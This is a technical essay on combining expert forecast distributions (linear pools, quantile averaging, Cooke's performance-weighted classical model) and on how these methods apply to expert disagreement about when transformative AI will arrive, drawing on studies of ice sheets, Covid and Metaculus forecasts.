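- The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is ∫ [*F*(*t*) − *H*(*t*)]² d*t*, where *H*(*t*) is 0 before the true date and 1 afterwards. If the forecast is a single date, the CRPS is the number of years by which it was wrong, so lower is better.
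- The quantile score measures how far each stated percentile was from the outcome. A miss above the 90% value costs nine times as much per unit as a miss below it. Averaged over many percentiles, the score approximates the CRPS.
- The Brier score is for yes-or-no questions. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better.

The log score and the CRPS can disagree about a forecast with two peaks. Here are the scores that the two-path example would get if each camp is certain of its own path:

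| Year of arrival | Linear pool, log score | Quantile averaging, log score | Linear pool, CRPS | Quantile averaging, CRPS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2032 | −2.3 | −7.0 | 6.9 years | 12.2 years |
| 2047 | −5.4 | −2.5 | 6.2 years | 1.2 years |
| 2062 | −3.7 | −7.0 | 9.3 years | 12.2 years |

The linear pool gives 2047 a very low density, yet its CRPS is better if transformative AI arrives in 2047 than if it arrives in either peak year, because the CRPS gives credit for probability on nearby dates. If the two-peaked forecast was correct, replacing the linear pool with one wide bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation would worsen the CRPS by only about 7% on average. The log score would worsen by 0.7, which means the bell curve typically gave the actual date about half the density that the linear pool did. A test that uses the CRPS may therefore barely penalize a rule that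 fills in the trough between the peaks. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (Wu and Griffin, 2026) recommends choosing a score according to how people will use the forecast.

### Why a linear pool of good forecasts is too wide

Hora (2004), in *Probability Judgments for Continuous Quantities*, was the first to prove that a linear pool of differing, well-calibrated distributions is not itself calibrated. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved the same for yes-or-no questions. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, gave a shorter proof that also shows the direction of the error.

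An expert's forecast for each question gives a cumulative probability at the true value. If the expert is calibrated, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 over many questions, because a tenth of the outcomes fall below the expert's 10% value, another tenth between the 10% and 20% values, and so on. Their variance is then 1/12. The linear pool averages the experts' cumulative probabilities. When calibrated experts don't always agree, this average varies less than their individual probabilities, so its variance is below 1/12. The pool's probabilities therefore bunch around 0.5, which means that its ranges are too wide.

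Combining well-calibrated forecasts can produce a range that is much too wide. Suppose a project has two stages of equally uncertain length, and each expert knows how long one stage will take but not the other. Both give 80% ranges for the total that are right 80% of the time. If the uncertainty follows bell curves, the linear pool's 80% range contains the outcome 96% of the time. Quantile averaging comes slightly closer to the intended 80%, at 93%. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) shows more generally that the pool's underconfidence grows in proportion to the experts' average disagreement. It also shows that, under some further conditions, quantile averaging is better calibrated than the linear pool but still not fully calibrated.

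The proof requires every expert to be calibrated, but two confident camps that disagree can't both be. If there were many disputes like the one in the two-path example, and each camp were right half the time, the fast camp's 80% range would contain only 40% of the outcomes, because it would miss whenever the slow camp was right. The linear pool would be almost perfectly calibrated, because outcomes on the fast path would be spread evenly over the lower half of its cumulative probabilities and outcomes on the slow path over the upper half. Quantile averaging would give an 80% range from 2041 to 2053, containing about 7% of the outcomes.

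So the usual objection to the linear pool applies in full when experts have each seen part of the evidence, but not when each is certain of a different path. In the imagined disputes, the pool is well calibrated only if the weights match how often each camp is right.

### Probabilities or quantiles

The best-known case for quantile averaging comes from economics. In *Is it better to average probabilities or quantiles?*, Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013) proved that averaging probabilities and averaging quantiles give the same mean, but that averaging quantiles always gives the lower variance. Quantile averaging also performed better when they tested both methods on forecasts of US growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters.

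James Taylor and Xiaochun Meng repeated the comparison in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* with data up to 2023, and added European forecasts, Covid deaths and electricity prices. The advantage mostly disappeared:

| What the forecasters predicted | Time ahead | Score | Quantile averaging compared with the linear pool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US growth | Same calendar year | CRPS | 0.2% worse |
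| US inflation | Same calendar year | CRPS | 1.4% better |
| Euro-area growth | Same calendar year | CRPS | 1.3% worse |
| Euro-area inflation | Same calendar year | CRPS | 1.6% worse |
| Euro-area unemployment | Same calendar year | CRPS | 2.9% worse |
| Covid deaths, all 52 US series | 1–4 weeks | Quantile score | 5.0% worse |
| Covid deaths, US total | 1–4 weeks | Quantile score | 5.5% better |
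| Electricity prices | 1 day | CRPS | 1.2–2.6% worse |

Most of these differences are small. The electricity data are the most reliable because they cover four years of daily forecasts for each hour of the day. When Taylor and Meng combined three models, the linear pool was significantly better for 7 of the 24 hours, and quantile averaging was significantly better for none. The Covid data cover 74 weeks of forecasts for the country, the 50 states and the District of Columbia, but these 52 series are far from independent because the same few waves hit most states.

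In forecasts of Covid deaths, the median did 1.9% better than the linear pool, and a pool that dropped the forecasts with the highest and lowest means did 2.8% better. Neither result applies to a panel split into two camps, because both rules favour the larger camp.

Taylor and Meng chose the angle for their own method, slanted averaging, from past data. Zero degrees gives quantile averaging and 90 degrees gives the linear pool. The best angle for most of the Covid series was between 80 and 85 degrees. When they combined two bell curves whose centres were three standard deviations apart, the result had two peaks only at angles above about 85 degrees. An angle that does well on Covid deaths could therefore remove the trough between two camps and hide their disagreement.

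### Overconfident experts

The strongest evidence against quantile averaging comes from formal studies of expert judgement. In these studies, experts also answer seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) compared the combining rules on 49 such studies, which included 530 experts and 580 seed questions and covered subjects such as volcanoes, ice sheets and invasive carp.

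Cooke's measure is the probability that a calibrated forecaster would fit the true answers as badly as the combined forecast did. A forecast fails if this probability is below 5%. Quantile averaging failed in 28 of the 49 studies and the linear pool in two. The probability was below 0.1% in 15 studies for quantile averaging and in one for the linear pool. Quantile averaging also gave less accurate medians, with a typical error of 63% of the true value, compared with 43% for the linear pool.

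The cause is partly mathematical. Cooke proves that the variance of a quantile average is never larger than the average of the experts' own variances, and doesn't depend on how far apart the experts are. In the two-path example, quantile averaging gives a standard deviation of 5 years whether the camps' centres are 3 years apart or 30. The experts' own ranges were also usually too narrow (only 26% of the experts would have passed Cooke's test), so averaging them gives another narrow range. The linear pool adds the distance between experts to the spread, which compensates for some of their overconfidence. Gneiting and Ranjan give the same explanation for the linear pool's success in practice.

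The economic forecasters were predicting the current year's growth or inflation, often with several months of data already available, so their forecasts were probably closer together and better calibrated than those of Cooke's experts. That could explain why the two rules nearly tied on the economic forecasts.

Cooke's test is better at catching ranges that are too narrow than ranges that are too wide. The studies had about 12 seed questions each. A perfectly calibrated forecaster's 90% ranges would contain all 12 answers 28% of the time, so a pool with much wider ranges could also contain all 12 without appearing miscalibrated. The results are good evidence that quantile averaging was overconfident, but weaker evidence that the linear pool's ranges had the right width.

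The results also varied widely between studies. Quantile averaging fitted the true answers better than the linear pool in 11 of the 49 studies. In a study listed as "Puig-oil", with six experts and 20 seed questions, the linear pool scored 0.88 and quantile averaging scored about 0.0000000002. Cooke found that the number of experts, the number of questions and the narrowness of the experts' ranges did little to predict where quantile averaging would fail. Failure depended on where the true values fell, which nobody knows in advance.

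Cooke recommends quantile averaging for a different task, interpolation. Suppose experts have estimated how widely a pollutant spreads 10 and 20 kilometres downwind, and the analyst needs the figure for 15. The linear pool might give a wider range at 15 kilometres than the experts gave at 20, which makes no sense. Quantile averaging gives a range between those for 10 and 20. An analyst could do the same on the slow path if an expert had given dates for computing power growing by a factor of 1.5 a year and by a factor of 2, but not by 1.75.

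### Epidemics with rival models

The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which published weekly combined forecasts of US deaths, used quantile averaging at first, switched to the median in July 2020, and moved to a weighted form of quantile averaging in November 2021.

Variation between models can be at least as large as variation within them. In *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty*, individual models tended to cover less than half the range that their combination covered.

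Howerton and colleagues advise choosing a combining rule according to why the models differ, and they tested this advice on a simulated epidemic in a town of 1,000 people. Two of their four models assumed that immunity wears off and two assumed that it lasts. Infections in a year can't exceed 1,000 if immunity lasts, but if it wears off, the disease either dies out after 500–1,000 infections or persists and causes 1,500–2,000. The linear pool kept a peak in each range. Quantile averaging moved the upper peak to 1,000–1,500, where the models had put little probability. Across ten versions of the truth, with 1,000 simulated outcomes each, the linear pool had a better CRPS than quantile averaging 84% of the time.

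The result was different for the highest number of new infections in a week. Waning immunity has little effect on this number, because the worst week usually comes in the first wave. The models therefore differed mainly in their estimates of how fast the disease spreads. When the true rate was the average of the models' estimates, so that their differences were noise, quantile averaging had the better CRPS 71% of the time.

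This is the closest parallel to a dispute over paths, but the researchers generated the outcomes with the same kind of model that made the forecasts. At least two of the four models always had the right assumption about immunity, but the paths that experts on transformative AI disagree about may both be wrong. The percentages also show only how often each rule won, not by how much.

### Correcting the pool with past outcomes

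An analyst with past outcomes can keep the linear pool and correct its width. Ranjan and Gneiting's beta-transformed pool replaces each cumulative probability *F*(*t*) with *B*(*F*(*t*)), where *B* is the cumulative curve of a beta distribution. The analyst chooses the beta distribution's two parameters to fit those outcomes. The forecast stays the same if both parameters are 1 and gets narrower if they are equal and larger than 1.

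The correction helps in some cases and hurts in others. In Taylor and Meng's Covid data, it did 14.6% better than the plain linear pool for total US deaths but 1.4% worse on average over all 52 series. Wu and Griffin (November 2026) let the correction change as new outcomes came in and tested it on nine exchange rates and US inflation. Calibration improved in both applications, and accuracy improved most clearly where the original forecasts were badly calibrated. In their simulations, a more flexible curve also corrected errors with several peaks, which the beta formula could not.

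The beta formula would be a poor way to adjust the combined forecast when experts are split into two camps, even if an analyst knew that timeline forecasts were usually too wide. With both parameters set to 2, it lowers the probability of arrival by 2032 in the two-path example from 25% to 16%. It narrows the overall forecast by moving the fast path's dates later and the slow path's dates earlier, but most of that width comes from not knowing which path is true.

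There are also no past arrivals of transformative AI from which to estimate the correction. Weather forecasters have such data, and *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) applies the beta-transformed pool to their forecasts of when an event will happen, which have the same form as forecasts of AI arrival dates. Combining even two sources this way requires estimating three numbers from training data, the two beta parameters and a weight.

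### Tests of the geometric mean of odds

The geometric mean of odds has done well on yes-or-no questions. *Combining Multiple Probability Predictions Using a Simple Logit Model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) combined 1,300 people's forecasts on 69 geopolitical questions. The geometric mean of odds had a better Brier score than the ordinary average or the median. Extremizing the result, which means raising the combined odds to a power above 1, improved the forecasts further. With a power of 2, for example, odds of 3 to 1 (75%) become 9 to 1 (90%).

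The rules ranked as follows on 847 resolved Metaculus questions, half of which had 78 or more forecasters. Log loss is the log score with its sign reversed, so lower is better in every column.

| Rule | Brier score, equal weights | Log loss, equal weights | Brier score, recent forecasts weighted more | Log loss, recent forecasts weighted more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.409 | 0.116 | 0.370 |
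| Median | 0.134 | 0.417 | 0.121 | 0.380 |
| Ordinary average | 0.138 | 0.438 | 0.122 | 0.392 |

The geometric mean of odds has the best score in every column, but by a small margin. With recent forecasts weighted more, its log loss equals that of a forecaster who always gave 69% to the answer that came true, compared with 68% for the ordinary average. Giving recent forecasts more weight helped more than changing the rule did, raising the ordinary average's figure from 65% to 68%.

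Extremizing worked less well on Metaculus than in the geopolitical study. With a power of 2.5, the Brier score improved from 0.116 to 0.115, but the log loss worsened from 0.370 to 0.386. Extremizing corrects underconfidence, so the best power depends on how underconfident the group is. Metaculus forecasters became less underconfident over time, so a power fitted to their early questions would have been too high for later ones.

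Questions like these also rarely test the combining rules where their results differ most. If the individual probabilities are between 10% and 90%, the geometric mean of odds and the ordinary average usually differ by less than three percentage points. Scoring unrelated yes-or-no questions can't reveal the inconsistency behind the gap of about 90 points in the two-path example.

### How far the results apply to transformative AI

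Most of these tests compare rules on questions where the rules give similar forecasts. The rules' scores then differ by only a few percent, so a researcher needs hundreds of outcomes to rank them. When experts split into two confident camps, the rules' forecasts differ far more. For example, quantile averaging assigns less than a hundredth as much probability density to 2032 as the linear pool does. No large set of resolved forecasts covers disputes like this.

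The time horizons are also very different. Most of the outcomes above became known within a year. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* found only eight Metaculus questions with scorable forecasts from five years before the answer was known. Forecasters who do well a month ahead may not do well two decades ahead, when they have to judge whether a trend will continue at all.

Even the arrival of transformative AI will provide little evidence about which rule an analyst should have used, because a single outcome favours whichever camp was right over any combination of the two. If transformative AI arrives in 2032, for example, the linear pool will have given that year much more density than quantile averaging did, but the fast camp will have given it twice as much as the linear pool.

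The reasons for these results are a better guide to choosing a rule than the rankings. The linear pool did well in Cooke's studies because the experts were overconfident and their disagreement showed how much they didn't know. An analyst normally needs outcomes to tell whether experts are overconfident. But when two camps give narrow ranges 30 years apart, at least one must be badly wrong, so the analyst knows before any outcome that the panel as a whole is overconfident. This is a good reason to combine the two camps' forecasts with the linear pool.

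The economic surveys are more relevant to experts who agree on the path, because these experts look at the same trends and differ by a few years, much as economists differ over next quarter's inflation. In the surveys, averaging probabilities instead of quantiles changed the score by less than 3%. Within a path, an analyst can reasonably use whichever method is easier and spend the time saved on estimating the probability of each path.

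The linear pool may still be too narrow if both camps are wrong, because it gives probability only to dates that at least one expert considered possible. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2040s in a way that neither camp has described, every expert will have given that date a very low probability, so their average will also be very low. This is another reason to ask each expert, before pooling, how likely their whole account is to be wrong.

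## Weighting experts by their track record

The comparisons so far gave every expert the same weight, which lets whoever invites the panel decide how much each path counts. A panel with two fast-camp experts for every slow-camp one gives the fast path two-thirds of the probability. Goossens and Cooke, in *Expert judgement*, raise a related worry that if experts' views reflect the institutions that employ them, equal weights favour the interests that fund the most institutions. They prefer to test the experts and give more weight to those who do well. When a forecast has two peaks, this risks removing one of them.

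### The classical model

Roger Cooke and colleagues developed the best-known test in the 1980s. They called it the classical model because it treats each expert as a statistical hypothesis and tests it in the classical way. It has six steps:

1. The analyst writes seed questions from the experts' own field. The experts must not know the answers.
2. For every seed question, and for the question of interest, each expert gives three values. The expert thinks the truth has a 5% chance of being below the first, a 50% chance of being below the second and a 95% chance of being below the third.
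3. These values divide the possible answers into four ranges. The analyst counts how many true answers fell in each range and turns the counts into a calibration score.
4. The analyst calculates an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges.
5. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off.
6. The analyst scales the weights to add up to 1 and combines the experts' distributions for the question of interest with a linear pool.

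A calibrated expert should find 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers in the four ranges. If *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the expected share in range *i*, *s*<sub>*i*</sub> the observed share and *n* the number of seeds, the test statistic is

2*n* × [*s*<sub>1</sub> log(*s*<sub>1</sub>/*p*<sub>1</sub>) + *s*<sub>2</sub> log(*s*<sub>2</sub>/*p*<sub>2</sub>) + *s*<sub>3</sub> log(*s*<sub>3</sub>/*p*<sub>3</sub>) + *s*<sub>4</sub> log(*s*<sub>4</sub>/*p*<sub>4</sub>)].

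The discrepancy is zero if the shares match exactly and grows as they diverge. The calibration score is the p-value of a chi-square test with three degrees of freedom. It gives the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance, so a higher score is better.

The information score measures how far an expert's distribution is from a flat one over an interval slightly wider than the span of all the experts' answers and the true value. With *r*<sub>*i*</sub> as the fraction of the interval in range *i*, the score for one question is the sum of *p*<sub>*i*</sub> log(*p*<sub>*i*</sub>/*r*<sub>*i*</sub>) over the four ranges. If the interval runs from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55, and one whose range is half as wide, with answers of 40, 50 and 60, scores about twice as much, 1.15.

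Calibration scores vary far more than information scores, so they largely determine the weights. In one panel of ice-sheet experts, calibration scores ranged over seven orders of magnitude, while information scores differed by at most a factor of three. Cooke intended this, because a narrow range is useful only if it tends to contain the truth.

The cut-off encourages honesty because, with it, experts can get their highest expected weight in the long run only by stating their true beliefs. The theory requires a cut-off but doesn't determine its value, so analysts usually find it by trial. They drop the expert with the lowest calibration score, recompute the pool, score the pool on the seeds as if it were an expert, and repeat. They then keep the highest-scoring pool.

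### An example with ten seeds

Suppose one expert is sure of the fast path and another is sure of the slow one. Both forecast the dates of ten AI milestones, all of which have since happened. The true dates fall as follows:

| Range | Expected out of 10 | Fast-path expert | Slow-path expert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the 5% date | 0.5 | 1 | 4 |
| Between the 5% and 50% dates | 4.5 | 4 | 3 |
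| Between the 50% and 95% dates | 4.5 | 4 | 2 |
| After the 95% date | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Test statistic | | 0.89 | 12.3 |
| Calibration score | | 0.83 | 0.006 |

The fast-path expert's 0.83 is the highest score possible with ten seeds. An expert whose ranges contained all ten dates, five on each side of the median, would score only 0.55, because one date in ten should fall outside. The slow-path expert gave each milestone a 5% chance of coming before their range began, and four did.

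If the two experts' ranges are equally wide, the fast-path expert gets about 130 times the weight of the slow-path expert. Giving the slow-path expert ranges half as wide would reduce the ratio only to about 65 to 1. At 130 to 1, the slow path's share in the two-path example falls from 50% to 0.8%, the chance of arrival after 2050 falls from 47% to 0.7%, and the median moves from 2038 to 2032. With a cut-off of 0.01, the slow-path expert gets no weight and the second peak disappears.

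A single answer makes a large difference. If one of the four early milestones had come just after the slow-path expert's 5% date, the expert's calibration score would be 0.047 instead of 0.006. The expert would pass the cut-off and get 5% of the weight, and the forecast would keep a small peak for the slow path.

### How the weights do on new questions

Weights chosen to fit a set of seed questions will look good on those same questions. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) examined 33 commissioned studies from 2006 to early 2015, each with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seed questions. Performance weighting beat equal weighting on the original seed questions in all but one study.

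Analysts can rarely check the forecasts that matter, because they ask experts about quantities that nobody can measure. Colson and Cooke therefore tested performance weighting on seed questions, whose answers are known. They set the weights with 80% of each study's seed questions, scored the pooled forecast on the other 20%, and averaged the scores over every possible split. Performance weighting had a higher combined score (calibration times information) than equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this lopsided would occur about 0.1% of the time.

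*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the test to 49 studies. Performance weighting outscored equal weighting in 42 of them, and its combined score was typically 1.6 times as high. The gain came from narrower ranges, since its average calibration score on the held-out seeds was lower, at 0.43 compared with 0.54 for equal weighting.

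Whether performance weighting is better therefore depends on how much a planner values narrow ranges, and the test is weak at detecting ranges that are too narrow. A study with ten seed questions leaves two for testing, and an expert whose 90% ranges contain only half of the true answers would still have both answers fall within range a quarter of the time.

People who only want a best estimate get most of the benefit from using a linear pool instead of averaging the experts' medians. In the 49 studies that Cooke and colleagues examined, then switching from equal weights to performance weights cut the typical error by only about another 12%, apparently measured on the same questions used to set the weights.

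### Criticism of the method

The decision analyst Robert Clemen first questioned how well performance weighting does on new questions in 2008. He removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights, and scored the combined forecast on the question he had removed. Performance weighting did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but no significant advantage when they expanded the set to 40.

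Cooke replied that removing one seed at a time is biased against performance weighting. Suppose one expert gives heads an 80% chance, another gives it 20%, and a series of tosses produces equal numbers of heads and tails. If each expert's weight is proportional to the probability they gave the results, the two weights are equal and the pool gives heads 50%. If the analyst removes one of the tails to test the pool on it, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the pool gives tails only 32%.

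The bias is real, but the example also shows a weakness. Weights that shift from 1:1 to 4:1 because of a single toss would also do worse on new tosses. The loss would be about 7% per toss, compared with 36% under Clemen's procedure.

The ice-sheet panel shows the same instability. It had 20 usable experts and 16 seeds, which Cooke and colleagues split into 13 for setting the weights and 3 for testing. There are 560 such splits. Eight experts received weight in at least one split, and seven of them had weights ranging from 0% to 100% depending on which seeds were left out. Cooke and colleagues conclude that such tests validate the method but not the particular weights in any one study.

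Other critics, including Kevin Wilson and Robert Winkler, have asked whether the differences between experts are lasting or just reflect tiredness, distraction and the choice of questions. Cooke and colleagues tested this by shuffling answers at random among the members of each panel, 1,000 times per study. If the differences were noise, the real panel's average calibration score should be above 95% of the shuffled averages in two or three of the 49 studies, but this happened in 20. Cooke and colleagues estimate that the experts in about a fifth of the studies may be interchangeable.

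This is strong evidence that some experts are consistently better at a given set of seed questions. It doesn't show that they are better at the question of interest, because only answers to seed questions were shuffled. Goossens and Cooke say that a fundamental assumption of the model is that past performance on the seeds indicates future performance.

The optimised cut-off is the biggest problem for a panel split into camps. Pooling experts who disagree widens the ranges on the seed questions and lowers the pool's information score, so the best-scoring pool often has very few members. The version with one overall weight per expert gave all the weight to a single person in 14 of the 33 studies, judging by the scores in Colson and Cooke's table. If that person is sure of one path, the pooled forecast has one peak, even if the panel was deeply divided.

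### The ice-sheet panels

Glaciologists have used the classical model to forecast sea level in 2100, a problem much like forecasting when transformative AI will arrive. Nobody can observe the outcome yet, models of the ice are incomplete, and experts disagree about mechanisms that could make the ice retreat much faster.

Jonathan Bamber and Willy Aspinall published the first of these elicitations in 2013. Their median estimate was that melting ice sheets would raise sea level by 29 cm between 2010 and 2100 if the world warmed by about 3.5°C, with a 90% range of 10 to 84 cm. Hylke de Vries and Roderik van de Wal reanalysed the answers by averaging the experts' quantiles. Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016) replied with a commentary that defended the original analysis and examined quantile averaging, which tends to give ranges that are too narrow.

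Colson and Cooke's data include a study called "IceSheets", with 10 experts and 11 seed questions, which is probably this one. On those questions, performance weighting had a combined score of 0.62 and equal weighting 0.25. But performance weighting gave all the weight to one expert, and it did 12% worse than equal weighting when Colson and Cooke tested it on held-out seed questions.

In 2018, Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues questioned a second panel, of 22 experts, at two-day workshops, one in Washington and one near London. They reported the results in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019). The experts answered 16 seed questions and then estimated snowfall, melting and the discharge of ice into the sea for Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica. The researchers dropped the answers of two experts who had misunderstood the definitions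 or the baseline.

The optimal cut-off would have kept only two experts. The researchers set it at 0.01 instead, which kept eight, because they wanted both workshops represented. The eight had a combined score of 0.48, only slightly below the 0.49 for the two experts alone. Weighting the whole panel equally gave ranges roughly twice as wide on the seed questions and a lower calibration score.

For the ice sheets themselves the difference was smaller. Kurowicka, Aspinall and Cooke (2024), in *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks*, reanalysed the 2018 answers and give these figures for the rise by 2100 with 5°C of warming:

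| Combination | Median | 95% value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal weights, processes independent | 46 cm | 173 cm |
| Performance weights, processes independent | 48 cm | 148 cm |
| Performance weights, processes linked | 44 cm | 165 cm |

The last row shows how the researchers preserved the long upper tail. They asked each expert how likely one process was to exceed its 95% value if another did. If the processes were independent, the answer would be 5%, but one expert put it at about 70% for melting and ice discharge in Greenland. They used these answers to calculate each expert's total for all the ice sheets, then pooled the totals. If they had pooled each process first and assumed independence, extreme outcomes would have partly cancelled out. An analyst who adds up the stages of the slow path faces the same problem, because whatever delays the discovery of a new idea may also delay the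 industry that builds on it.

The linear pool also kept the disagreement among the highest-scoring experts, who were well calibrated on the seed questions but still disagreed on the main one. The top two had 28% and 30% of the weight, and their average forecasts were 79 cm and 43 cm. Among the eight who passed the cut-off, the 95% values ran from just under 1 metre to 2.1 metres.

Of the 22 experts, seven thought the recent loss of ice in West Antarctica was mostly due to natural variability, seven attributed it more to external causes such as warming, and eight thought the two mattered equally. The researchers chose the cut-off to represent both workshops, but it could still have left out one of these three opinions. *The Quality of Experts' Probabilities Obtained Through Formal Elicitation Techniques*, written by Winkler, Hora and Baca (1992) for the US nuclear regulator, lists a variety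 of viewpoints among the criteria for choosing a panel, because it makes the panel more likely to cover the full range of uncertainty. Weighting the experts afterwards can reduce that variety.

### What seeds exist for AI

The best seed questions closely resemble the question of interest. Goossens and Cooke give the example of a toxic cloud, whose spread is impractical to measure at 50 kilometres, so the analyst can use measurements at 1 kilometre as seeds. If no close seeds exist, questions from a neighbouring field can be used. Reputation is not a substitute for seed questions, as Cooke writes in the magazine Resources that good forecasting doesn't correlate with citations or status.

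For AI, the closest seeds are short-term forecasts of benchmarks, revenue and use. The LEAP panel has produced many. Because its members usually give quartiles, the classical model would work with four ranges of 25% each. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, includes several such questions in the October 2026 review of 18 months of forecasts:

| Quantity | Forecast | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
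| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes with 80% reliability | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
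| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's two benchmark forecasts were too low even though they were higher than most. AI's progress in mathematics surprised people the most. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Todd gave a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027.

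Superforecasters and the public underestimated the pace of AI progress the most. Company leaders were the only group to overestimate it, and only slightly. Todd suggests that reading the leaders' "six months" as six to 18 months would have given good forecasts. Events have moved at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, which makes that scenario one of the more accurate forecasts.

This ranking doesn't yet give us weights, because Todd mostly compares single numbers and the classical model scores ranges. Someone with a low median and a wide range could still be well calibrated. Todd's own formal forecasts show that a few questions can't settle much. Three of the five outcomes fell inside Todd's ranges, which is about right if they were 50% ranges. If they were 90% ranges, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would still miss two or more about 8% of the time.

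An analyst who turns such questions into seeds has to avoid several traps:

- **Inside knowledge.** Experts must not know the answers, but laboratory staff have often seen results from unreleased models. Their forecasts would then be narrow and accurate for reasons that don't help with a date in the 2040s.
- **Selection.** If the seeds ask when AI will reach a milestone, only the milestones it has reached have answers. Using only those favours people who expected everything early. The example with ten seeds has this flaw. Asking for the value of a quantity on a fixed date avoids it.
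- **Choice of subject.** Most forecasters, Todd included, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Seeds about benchmarks would give more weight to people who expected rapid progress, while seeds about the economy might give it to people who expect slow change.
- **Dependence.** The calibration test assumes that the seeds are independent. Todd attributes many of the early misses to one uncertainty, whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last. A forecaster who got that wrong would miss on most benchmarks at once.

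Treating related seeds as independent can greatly exaggerate the difference between experts. If ten related seeds contain only as much information as five independent ones, the ratio between the two experts' calibration scores falls from 130 to about 9. If all ten depend on a single trend and amount to one question, the ratio is only 1.3. Cooke's software already reduces the effective number of seeds when some experts skip questions, so an analyst could do the same for seeds that move together.

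Goossens and Cooke also recommend that everyone with a stake in the result commit to the method beforehand. For AI, they should also commit to the list of seed questions, since anyone who knows how the past 18 months turned out can choose questions that favour either camp.

### Whether recent skill applies to an untested path

Experts' records over the past 18 months deserve some weight. The fast path to transformative AI in the early 2030s depends on the trends covered by the seed questions continuing for a few more years. Someone who misjudged those trends for 2026 had a wrong picture of how current methods improve, and their forecast for 2030 is probably less reliable. Cooke and colleagues' shuffled panels also suggest that differences in accuracy between experts usually persist across questions of the same kind. Some experts who favored the slow path predicted that progress would already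 be slowing, and they were wrong about something important to their case.

However, other versions of the slow path imply the same near future as the fast one. An expert could expect current methods to keep improving quickly on well-defined tasks until about 2029 and then stall because they can't open new fields of research. That expert might have forecast every benchmark in Todd's table correctly. Weighting by the seeds would then give equally high weights to this expert and to someone who expects no stall. Scores on the seeds can't show which of the two is right, because the experts disagree only about what happens later.

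In the toxic cloud example, measurements at 1 kilometre are useful seeds for 50 kilometres because the same physics governs both distances. People on the slow path deny that the equivalent is true of AI, because they think whatever drives progress today will stop working before it produces transformative AI. Assuming that skill at short-term forecasts carries over to long-term ones therefore means siding with people on the fast path on this point.

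All forecasters faced the same surprise in the past 18 months, which was that AI progressed faster than the consensus expected. Someone who always expects faster progress than the consensus would have scored well, whatever their reasons. If progress slows in 2028, the same person will score badly and the ranking may reverse.

A track record may not transfer even between short-term questions, as the example of superforecasters shows. Colson and Cooke cite the selection of superforecasters as support for performance weighting, since the tournament that identified them in effect gave zero weight to 98% of its participants. But they earned their record on geopolitical questions, and an analyst who had used those questions as seeds in early 2025 would have given the most weight to one of the groups that underestimated AI the most.

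On balance, experts' recent forecasting accuracy is useful for judging how far to trust their dates for transformative AI if progress follows the fast path, but it is weak evidence about whether progress will follow that path.

### Weighting within each path

An analyst can act on that difference by using performance weights for the dates on each path but not for the choice between the paths. This requires the conditional questions described earlier, in which every expert gives dates for both paths. The combined forecast is then

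*F*(*t*) = *p* × [*v*<sub>1</sub>*F*<sub>1,fast</sub>(*t*) + *v*<sub>2</sub>*F*<sub>2,fast</sub>(*t*) + …] + (1 − *p*) × [*u*<sub>1</sub>*F*<sub>1,slow</sub>(*t*) + *u*<sub>2</sub>*F*<sub>2,slow</sub>(*t*) + …],

where *p* is the probability of the fast path, the weights *v* come from seeds relevant to the fast path, and the weights *u* come from seeds relevant to the slow one. Each set of weights adds up to 1.

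Suppose two equally informative experts centre the fast path on 2030 and 2034, and their calibration scores are 0.83 and 0.047. The first gets 95% of the weight, so the centre of the fast path moves from 2032 to about 2030. The slow path keeps its 50%, and the chance of arrival after 2050 stays at 47%. When the analyst instead weighted across the paths, scores like these nearly eliminated the slow path.

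Short-term forecasts of benchmarks and computing power make good seed questions for the fast path. The slow path needs seed questions from a neighbouring field, such as how long earlier technologies took to go from a first working idea to widespread use. Experts could look up many of these answers, so they would have to respond in a supervised session. Skill at such questions may also have little to do with skill at forecasting AI, so if the seeds don't separate the experts clearly, equal weights are the safer choice for the slow path. Colson and Cooke similarly suggest that an analyst might use equal weights when performance weights do better on the original seeds but not on held-out ones.

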